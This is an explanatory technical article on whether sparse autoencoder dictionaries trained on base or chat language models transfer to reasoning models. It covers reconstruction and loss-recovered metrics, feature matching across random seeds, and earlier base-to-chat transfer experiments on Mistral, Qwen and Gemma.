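# Do sparse autoencoders and crosscoders built on base and chat models still work on reasoning models?

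## Sparse dictionaries and reasoning training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It represents that activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic, a tone or a piece of syntax. Researchers use dictionaries to see which concepts are active while a model processes text, and to change the model's output by strengthening or suppressing a feature.

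Much of this work began on base models, which are only pretrained on text, and on chat models, which are also trained to follow instructions. Since early 2025, developers have increasingly added reasoning training, which teaches a model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Whether a dictionary from before that training still describes the model afterwards depends on what the dictionary captured and what the training changed.

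### Activations, directions and features

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector that starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. All communication between layers goes through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to look for what the model is representing.

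The individual numbers in such a vector are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) summarises this as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed mixture of the vector's coordinates. This works because only a few features are relevant at any one token, so their directions seldom interfere badly.

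An SAE tries to recover those directions. Write $x$ for the activation vector at one token. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the active features:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, each $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this token, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder stores its direction. The dictionary has many more features than the vector it describes has dimensions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) cites dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B with 32,000 and 128,000 features, 8 and 32 times the width of that model's residual stream.

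Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. The original recipe minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of feature activity. Without some such constraint an SAE could copy its input by using many features at once and isolate nothing. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

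The L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, so it pulls all the active features towards zero as well as limiting how many are active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest feature activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises the reconstruction error alone, and L0, the number of active features per token, is fixed at $k$. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so one token may use a single feature and another more than 80. When the trained SAE is in use, there may be no batch to rank against, so the method uses a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. *Persistent Sparse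 Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs, with a threshold estimated from training statistics.

This choice matters when someone applies an old dictionary to a new model. A TopK dictionary assigns exactly $k$ features to any vector, so L0 stays fixed and a mismatch can show up only in the reconstruction error. A BatchTopK dictionary keeps a threshold calibrated on the old model's activations. On the new model, it may activate more or fewer features than before, which changes both L0 and the reconstruction error.

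An SAE's reconstructions are also inexact on the model it was trained on. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. An SAE's performance on a reasoning model therefore means little unless it is compared with the SAE's performance on its original model.

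### Routes to a reasoning model

The first route is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied it directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A rule-based checker rewarded each response for a correct final answer (a match with the reference, or code that passed its tests) and for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The algorithm then compared each response with the others in its group,

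$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

and made responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Nothing in the reward judged the reasoning itself. After 10,400 steps the result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, against 15.6% at the start. Its responses also grew much longer.

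DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 in four stages: supervised fine-tuning of the base model on a few thousand readable reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, supervised training on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Accounts differ on which model the second supervised round started from. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes it as continuing from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint, but according to the training details in *DeepSeek-R1*, it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. If the latter is right, the first reinforcement-learning run shaped the final weights only through the examples it generated. Either way, a difference between R1 and its base model cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, so R1-Zero is better suited to isolating the effect of reinforcement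 learning.

Distillation is the second route, and it produced the models small enough for most interpretability researchers to work with. DeepSeek-AI took the same 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning traces with correct answers and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. It then trained smaller existing models to reproduce them token by token, for two to three epochs. The traces came from the checkpoint after R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, so "distilled from R1" is slightly loose. The parents are a mixed group:

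| Distilled model | Parent | Kind of parent | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics-focused base | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics-focused base | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | General base | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | General base | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | General base | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
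| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

These details are easy to get wrong, and they change what a transfer experiment measures. Qwen2.5-7B is not the direct parent of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so if a dictionary for the first fails on the second, the failure could be due to the parent's mathematics specialisation rather than the reasoning traces. Comparing the 70B model with its parent means comparing a reasoning model with a chat model. The 8B Llama model is the most convenient case, because its parent is a general base model with existing TopK dictionaries, *Llama Scope* (2024).

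The third route produces hybrid models, such as the Qwen3 family that Alibaba released in 2025. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and the user can switch between them in the prompt. Both modes use the same weights, so comparing them is different from comparing a model before and after training.

### Two changes at once

Reasoning training changes both a model's weights and the text it processes, which is now mostly its own long reasoning traces. Either change could stop a dictionary trained on the base or chat model from working, and running that dictionary on a reasoning model as it generates traces doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

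Training changes the model's weights, which can tilt the direction the model uses for a concept. The old encoder still measures activations against the old direction, so it registers the concept more weakly and may miss it altogether. When the feature does activate, the decoder adds the old direction, and the discrepancy becomes part of the reconstruction error. If training creates a direction with no counterpart in the old model, the dictionary has no entry for it. Unchanged behaviour is poor evidence that a dictionary still works. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. The old dictionary would nevertheless be useless on the rotated model. Fine-tuning has no obvious reason to rotate the whole stream, since it starts from the parent's weights and rewards only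 changes in output, but smaller shifts are quite possible.

It is hard to infer from the training recipe how far the weights move. DeepSeek-AI's reinforcement learning penalized drift from a reference model, but the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that a model can diverge significantly from its starting point over thousands of steps. Within each distilled family, Qwen and Llama, the smaller models had higher learning rates, which might mean larger shifts, though learning rates are hard to compare across model sizes.

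Differences in the text could also make a dictionary work less well on a reasoning model. In R1-Zero's responses, the word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found a five- to sevenfold rise over training, some of which may be due to longer responses. Reasoning traces that run to thousands of tokens, with frequent uses of "wait" and "alternatively", are very unlike an ordinary web page. A dictionary has a limited number of entries and its training loss is an average over tokens, so a pattern that is very rare in the training text gets few or no entries. Shu and colleagues list poor capture of rare concepts among the known weaknesses of standard SAEs, and this weakness has already prompted variants trained on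 specialised text.

Base models may already have been trained on some reasoning traces. DeepSeek-AI states that the pretraining data of DeepSeek-V3-Base contained so much mathematics and code that the model had seen a significant volume of them, and that some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. But a dictionary is trained only on activations from the text its developers run through the model, which can be much narrower than the model's pretraining data. That text may differ from reasoning traces more in length than in content. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on contexts of 64 tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues on web text cut into sequences of at most 128. The examples in DeepSeek-AI's supervised set average 5,355 tokens. A dictionary trained either way would have had no training on activations from deep inside a long argument.

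Experiments can separate the effects of changed text and changed weights. Running the base model on reasoning traces changes only the text, while running the reasoning model on ordinary web text changes only the weights. If the dictionary fails on the base model when it processes traces, the cause is at least partly the dictionary's training data, and more suitable text might fix the problem without any new model. If the dictionary fails on the reasoning model even with web text, the model's representations have changed. The two effects may not be additive, because a change in the weights might show only on long traces, so the full comparison needs all four pairings of model and text. Switching a hybrid model's thinking mode on and off is a partial shortcut, since it changes the text while the weights stay fixed.

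### Why reuse matters

Training new dictionaries takes a lot of compute, which is the practical reason to hope that old ones still work on reasoning models. The standard approach trains a separate SAE for each layer. Shu and colleagues report that Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models, used 4 billion tokens for each dictionary of about 16,000 features and 16 billion for those with a million. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for GPT-4. For comparison, DeepSeek-AI's entire supervised set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens (804,745 examples at the average length), roughly what one of the smaller Gemma dictionaries used. Collecting activations also means running the subject model over all that text, which takes a lot of compute for a model of R1's size, although dictionaries trained on R1 do now exist. Developers also release new checkpoints often, and each would need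 new dictionaries if the old ones didn't work.

One intermediate option is to fine-tune an existing SAE. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE trained on GPT-4o's base model and then fine-tuned on the chat model's activations over chat-formatted conversations. Another option is to train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models together. Both options require new training, and the features may shift in the process.

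The other reason is that existing evidence about features might not hold after reasoning training. Researchers have labelled many features, usually by collecting the passages that activate a feature most strongly and summarising what they have in common, and have published findings about what particular features do. A label implies that we can describe when the feature is active and that its effects on later layers fit the description. Bricken and colleagues require both of a good decomposition. Reasoning training could make either claim false while the other remains true. As a hypothetical example, a feature labelled as hesitation in dialogue might become active at every "wait" in a proof, where its downstream effect is to start a check of the previous line.

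Feature labels are often too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automated scoring method gave a high score to the much broader explanation "stop". Such an error can be missed on the text used to produce the label and become apparent only on a different kind of text. Citing a base model's feature labels in a claim about a reasoning model assumes that each feature's direction, activation rule and effects have all carried over, and a low reconstruction error does not establish all three.

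## What it means for a dictionary to transfer

A study that reports "transfer" usually measures one property of a dictionary, but readers can easily assume the result covers several. Four properties matter here, and a dictionary built on a base or chat model can keep any one of them on a reasoning model while losing another.

| Sense | What has to hold on the new model | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
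| Reconstruction | The old dictionary rebuilds the new model's activations | Compare activations with their reconstructions |
| Meaning | A feature is still active on the same concept | Check whether the old label predicts where the feature is active |
| Causal role | Steering with a feature or ablating it has the same effect | Intervene in both models and compare the changes in output |
| Coverage | The dictionary has an entry for everything the new model represents | Look for structure in what the reconstructions leave out |

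Ablating a feature means subtracting its contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, from the activation and running the later layers on the result. Reconstruction and coverage describe the dictionary as a whole, while meaning and causal role belong to individual features. Nearly all the features might therefore keep their meaning and causal role while the few that someone wants to use lose them.

### How the four come apart

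A dictionary can still reconstruct activations in a new model even when some of its features no longer mean the same thing. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature Drift* that base-model dictionaries reconstruct chat-model activations fairly well. They then ranked features in Gemma-2-2B by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same, so some features had apparently changed roles in the chat model. The comparison is imperfect because the activations came from the end of the chat template in one model and from a line break in the other.

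A more direct test of meaning would use detection scoring, one of the automatic checks in Paulo and Belrose (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A language model receives a feature's label and a set of passages, then picks out the passages where the feature is active. To test transfer, the label should be the one written for the base or chat model, and the activations should come from the reasoning model. A high score for a new label written on the reasoning model is much weaker evidence of transfer, because that label can fit whatever the feature does now. High scores are also easy to get. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs for randomly initialised models often score about as well as SAEs for trained models.

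Some studies assume that a dictionary's features keep their meaning in a new model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies a dictionary to fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B and attributes any change in a feature's activity to a change in the model's representations, because the dictionary is fixed. That inference is right, but a feature could activate more weakly because the direction representing its concept has shifted rather than because the model represents the concept more weakly.

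Two features can also be active on the same inputs and still differ in their effects. The clearest example comes from vision models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds, ablated a feature in one SAE and its counterpart in another, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. The error was the squared distance between the two changes divided by the squared size of the first, and the pass threshold was 0.25. For one pair, the features' contributions at the layer itself matched to within 0.178, but the output error was 0.451, and the mismatch persisted on new images. Such pairs were rare, and agreement at the layer gave the wrong prediction for only about 1% of pairs. However, both features in Li's experiment fed into identical later layers, whereas reasoning training changes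 those layers too, so agreement at one layer is probably a worse guide to a feature's causal role in a reasoning model.

A feature can keep its causal role in a model that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Steering adds a decoder direction to the activation without using the encoder, so one old direction may work well even if most of the others no longer do. The direction doesn't have to be exact. Galichin and colleagues combined 64 base-dictionary features into a direction that had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the chat model's own refusal direction, yet ablating it suppressed refusals about as effectively as ablating the model's own.

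Coverage is the hardest property to check, because nobody has a list of what a language model represents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by making synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match the data. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The TopK version recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. If reasoning training adds many rare features, we should expect this kind of failure.

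The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps 100 features per token, and the reasoning model represents 150 things at one token in a proof. Even if the dictionary has an entry for each of the 150, it can use only 100 at once, so its reconstruction suffers.

### What the reconstruction metrics leave out

Most evidence on transfer consists of reconstruction scores. Explained variance compares the dictionary's error with the error from always predicting the average activation:

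$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and always predicting the new model's mean activation scores 0. An old dictionary can do worse than that on an unfamiliar model, so its score can fall below 0. Both averages use squared lengths, so a few tokens with very large activations can dominate the result. *Gemma Scope* (2024) uses the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained, and notes that it doesn't measure how the error affects the model's predictions.

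Papers also compute explained variance in different ways. The formula in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the variance of the error in the numerator instead of its mean square, so it ignores any constant error. If reasoning training shifts every activation by the same amount in a direction that the old dictionary lacks, this version of the metric would not drop.

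Reconstruction cosine is the average cosine of the angle between an activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{cos} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\lVert x\rVert_2\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert_2}\right]$$

Cosine similarity ignores length, so a reconstruction with the right direction but half the correct length still scores 1. It also counts the component that all activations share. Suppose every activation has a shared component of length 3 and an orthogonal component of length 1 that varies from token to token and averages to zero. A dictionary that always returned just the shared component would have a cosine of $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ and an explained variance of zero. A reconstruction with a cosine above 0.9 may therefore be much worse than it looks.

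Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activations with reconstructions while the model runs, and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the actual next token. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the score as

$$\mathrm{LR} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}$$

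where $\mathrm{CE}(x)$ is the loss with the original activations, $\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x})$ the loss with reconstructions, and $\mathrm{CE}(0)$ the loss with the activations set to zero. The same quantity appears as the "CE loss score" in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026).

Loss recovered can hide large differences between dictionaries because its baseline is the model's loss with the residual stream set to zero. That damages the model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues report that their largest GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, even though it heavily damaged GPT-4's predictions. Similarly, if a model's loss is 2.0 normally and 10.0 with the activations zeroed, a dictionary that raises the loss to 2.1 recovers 98.75%, and one that raises it to 2.3 recovers 96.25%. The second dictionary increases the loss three times as much, but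 its score is only 2.5 percentage points lower. *Gemma Scope* avoids this problem by reporting the increase in loss itself as its main metric.

Two dictionaries with equal explained variance can raise a model's loss by different amounts, because the effect of an error depends on more than its size. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), earlier work found that SAE errors raised a model's loss more than random errors of the same size, but follow-up studies found that the gap disappeared with a different kind of random error.

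Loss recovered is also a limited measure for reasoning models because it averages over tokens in existing text. Most of those tokens may be easy to predict, while the success of a long solution may depend on a few steps. A dictionary could therefore recover nearly all the loss and still cause the model to answer incorrectly. A stricter test would be to have the model write its whole trace with the reconstructions in place of its activations, then grade the answers.

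### A direction the dictionary misses

A small calculation shows how little reconstruction metrics reveal about coverage. Let the old part of an activation be a vector $u$ of length 1. Reasoning training adds a component of length 0.3 in a new direction $v$, orthogonal to $u$. The old dictionary rebuilds $u$ perfectly and misses $v$ completely:

$$x = u + 0.3\,v, \qquad \hat{x} = u$$

$$\cos(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.958, \qquad \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2} = \frac{0.09}{1.09} \approx 8.3\%$$

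The dictionary has lost everything reasoning training added, yet the cosine is 0.958 and over 91% of the squared length is intact. Both figures stay high mainly because lengths are squared, so a component of length 0.3 contributes only 0.09.

Suppose that $v$ appears on one token in a hundred, as a feature for noticing a mistake might. The average cosine is then 0.9996, and the dictionary loses about 0.09% of the total squared length. Real dictionaries are also imperfect on the old part. If this one already missed 10% of it, the new direction would raise the total loss from 10% to about 10.08%. A change that small could easily be noise, since in one of Li's settings, five SAEs that differed only in their random seed left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance unexplained.

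The calculation assumes that no old feature responds to $v$. In practice, a dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, and some combination of old features will usually approximate a new direction. Reconstruction then looks even better, but the new concept appears as a mix of old features whose labels misdescribe it.

Researchers are more likely to find the new behaviour in the error if they average separately over the tokens where it occurs. For example, they could collect the error vectors $x - \hat{x}$ at every "wait" in a set of reasoning traces and average the vectors themselves. A direction missing from every reconstruction would remain in the average, while unrelated errors would largely cancel. Computing the same average for the base model on the same tokens would show which part of the error was already there.

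### Comparison with a native dictionary

To judge whether an old dictionary transfers to a reasoning model, its score has to be compared with that of a native dictionary, trained on the reasoning model itself, which would also fall short of perfect. If the old dictionary explains 70% of the variance in the model's activations, almost nothing was lost if a native one explains 72% on the same tokens, but a good deal was lost if it explains 90%. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for pruning. It compares a dictionary for the original Gemma-2-2B with one trained from scratch on a pruned version of the model, and finds only modest reductions in reconstruction quality.

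The two dictionaries need the same number of features and the same L0. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for reconstruction error in terms of both. For a GPT-4 dictionary with 131,072 features, it gives a normalised error of about 0.42 with 32 active features and 0.34 with 128. This 0.08 difference is about as large as the loss from missing a direction of length 0.3 on every token. A mismatch in L0 could therefore look like a failure of transfer or hide a real one.

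The amount of training data matters too, because an undertrained native dictionary makes the transferred one look better by comparison. Galichin and colleagues trained their base dictionaries on 2 billion tokens and their chat dictionaries on 0.5 billion, a limitation they acknowledge. Reconstruction may also stop improving long before the features stabilize. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a small transformer trained on arithmetic where the SAE's reconstruction loss plateaued by epoch 20, while the agreement between features from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. A native dictionary can therefore be trained well enough to compare reconstruction but not features.

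The right text for training the native dictionary depends on the question. Training it on the old dictionary's corpus isolates the effect of the changed weights, while training it on reasoning traces shows how much a researcher would gain in practice by replacing the old dictionary.

A poor dictionary's score is also a useful baseline for judging transfer. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for ordinary SAEs. Their directions were not purely random, since the constraint left them some room to adapt. But these SAEs scored only six points below ordinary ones, so a five-point gap between an old dictionary and the native one is not clear evidence that the old one transferred well.

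### Matching features between dictionaries

With a native dictionary, researchers can also check which old features have a counterpart in it. The two dictionaries don't list their features in the same order, so researchers have to match them first. The standard method is to compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions and accept pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7. Some researchers have used the same test to argue that reasoning features are new.

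The simplest rule matches each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Several features can then have the same match, so if three old features for line breaks are all closest to one new feature, they count as three matches. One-to-one matching pairs each feature with at most one other, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The choice makes little difference in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, obtained nearly identical sets of matched features under both rules, and Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matched features.

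The criterion for a match has a larger effect, and the scores' names don't always make that criterion clear. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), the "fraction paired" is the fraction of features whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.7, while "shared features" must also have matching encoder directions. The "mean correlation coefficient" in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is the average cosine over one-to-one pairs and doesn't measure correlation between activations.

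Average similarity should also be compared with chance, because the best match among thousands of random directions will be fairly close to any given direction, especially in a small model. For the 128-dimensional arithmetic transformer in *Timescale Separation*, the mean best-match cosine ended at 0.73. This was 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, so chance alone would give about 0.30.

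Even a close geometric match between two features is weak evidence that they play the same causal role. Across Li's three main settings, only 12% to 70% of one-to-one pairs had closely matching effects when ablated. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed this test. The rule that best predicted success from the two cosines required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96. Some pairs failed because features with similar directions are active on different inputs. Features can also be matched by where they are active, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this using each feature's average activity on 50,000 images. Matching this way didn't change how the paper's methods ranked for consistency across seeds, so decoder cosine may be good enough for comparing whole dictionaries even though it is unreliable for a particular pair.

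### The ceiling set by random seeds

Even two dictionaries for the same model don't match completely. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the output of a feedforward layer in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of features were shared. For SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. Many of the unmatched features had sensible explanations, so they weren't simply noise. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

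The ceiling depends on how the SAEs are built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with more features or a higher $k$, and more overlap with longer training or with older SAEs that use the L1 penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Their dictionaries were smaller, and they compared only decoder directions, so this result doesn't contradict the 30% figure for Llama.

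Their experiments also suggest why features fail to match. Features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction. As a group, however, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, and different SAEs seem to divide that region differently. An old feature may therefore have no counterpart in a new dictionary even if the model hasn't changed.

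A match rate between a dictionary trained on a base or chat model and one trained on the reasoning model means little without a baseline. To get that baseline, researchers can train a second dictionary on the older model with a different random seed and measure how many features the two share. If two base-model dictionaries share 30% of their features, and the base and reasoning dictionaries share 27%, reasoning training accounts for at most a small part of the mismatch. Without the baseline, the 27% could be mistaken for evidence that most of the reasoning model's features are new.

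A shared starting point can instead make two dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed, and they suspect that this explains some earlier success in matching features across layers. Fine-tuning an old dictionary on a reasoning model links the two dictionaries much more strongly, because each new feature starts out as an old one. The appropriate control is to fine-tune a second copy on the old model for just as long and measure how far its features move.

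## Transfer between base and chat models

Before reasoning models became common, researchers asked whether a base model's dictionary still worked after chat training. Later papers usually cite a 2024 experiment by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, who followed it up the same year in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. The base dictionaries mostly transferred, which set expectations for reasoning models. But some measures held up much better than others, and transfer failed completely in one of the three model families.

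### Swapping the dictionaries

The team trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, then ran each SAE on the other model. It did this for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, at a middle layer of the residual stream. All the SAEs learned from the Pile, a general text corpus, and the main evaluation used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the same corpus without chat formatting. The weights therefore changed while the kind of text stayed the same. These are the results for Mistral:

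| Dictionary | Model | L0 | Explained variance | Normal loss | Loss with reconstructions | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 1.51 | 1.63 | 98.71% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 1.51 | 1.79 | 96.82% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% |

Setting the activations at that layer to zero raises the loss to 10.37, so the score for the base dictionary on the chat model is

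$$\mathrm{LR} = 1 - \frac{1.80 - 1.70}{10.37 - 1.70} = 1 - \frac{0.10}{8.67} \approx 98.85\%$$

The native dictionary recovers 99.01%, close to the base dictionary's score, but the two differ more in explained variance. The base dictionary leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the native one, so its error is about 27% larger. It also uses more features per token (126 instead of 101), so it would probably have done even worse at the same L0.

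The base dictionary harms the model's predictions only about 16% more than the native one does (1.15% of the loss unrecovered, against 0.99%). Much of its extra error must therefore lie in parts of the activation that hardly affect next-token prediction on the Pile. Those parts may be unimportant, or may matter for behaviour that is rare in ordinary text, such as refusing a request. *Gemma Scope* found a similar pattern on 1,024 responses from Gemma 2 9B's chat version. Base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than native ones did, but left more variance unexplained. This may be because chat training mostly re-weights existing features and adds a few that have little effect on next-token prediction.

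Transfer from chat to base was weaker. The chat dictionary raised the base model's loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own dictionary.

For Qwen's chat model, the native dictionary explained more of the variance than the base dictionary (76.1% against 59.2%) but also raised the loss more (by 0.43 against 0.24). This may be because the base dictionary's reconstructions partly undid the effect of chat training, which had made the model worse at predicting the Pile (a loss of 2.99, against 2.29 for the base model). In a separate instruction test, the base dictionary even lowered the chat model's loss, from 4.20 to 3.69. A reconstruction error that lowers the loss in this way improves the loss recovered score, although it means that the reconstruction has lost something chat training added.

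### Outlier tokens and Gemma

These figures leave out tokens with unusually long activation vectors, which the swapped dictionaries reconstructed very badly. The excluded tokens were mostly line breaks and the special token at the start of a text, and made up about 0.2% of tokens in the Mistral chat model. Including them lowers the base dictionary's explained variance on that model from 60.9% to 32.2% and raises its L0 from 126 to 170. To raise L0 that much, they must activate an average of roughly 20,000 features each. On Qwen's chat model, including such tokens lowers explained variance from 59.2% to −160.2%.

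On Gemma v1 2B, the base model's dictionary failed to transfer to the chat model even without the outliers. Using its reconstructions raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, and explained variance was about −1,500%. A dictionary trained on the chat model raised the loss by only 0.06, so the chat model's activations were not inherently hard to reconstruct. The team attributed the failure to an unusually large change in Gemma's weights between the base and chat versions. That is plausible, but one failure isn't enough to determine how much the weights can change before transfer fails.

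The problem did not recur in Gemma 2. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model raised the loss by 0.863 on that model and by 0.886 on the chat model. Chat training made little difference to how well the autoencoder worked in this case, though the autoencoder considerably degraded both models.

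### Instructions and responses

Chat models are mostly used for conversations, so the team also tested Mistral on about 50 instructions from the Alpaca dataset and the chat model's responses to them. On the responses, the base dictionary explained 49.7% of the variance and the native one 54.4%. The gap was smaller than on the Pile, mainly because the native dictionary explained much less of the variance than it had there. It had also been trained only on the Pile.

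The native and base dictionaries both roughly tripled the chat model's loss on its own responses, from 0.16 to 0.46 and 0.49 respectively, even though loss recovered was above 97% for both. The original loss was so low because the model had always chosen its most likely next token. A reasoning trace is also a model's own output, so a dictionary trained on general text could do just as badly there while still matching a native dictionary trained on the same text.

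### Repair by fine-tuning

Briefly fine-tuning a base dictionary on the chat model's activations fixed most of the outlier problem. For Mistral, fine-tuning used 5 million tokens of the Pile, about 0.6% of the 800 million used to train an SAE from scratch. With outliers included, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the native dictionary's 69.4%, and L0 fell from 170 to 86. For Qwen, fine-tuning on 2.5 million activations raised explained variance from −160.2% to 74.2%, compared with 76.2% for the native dictionary.

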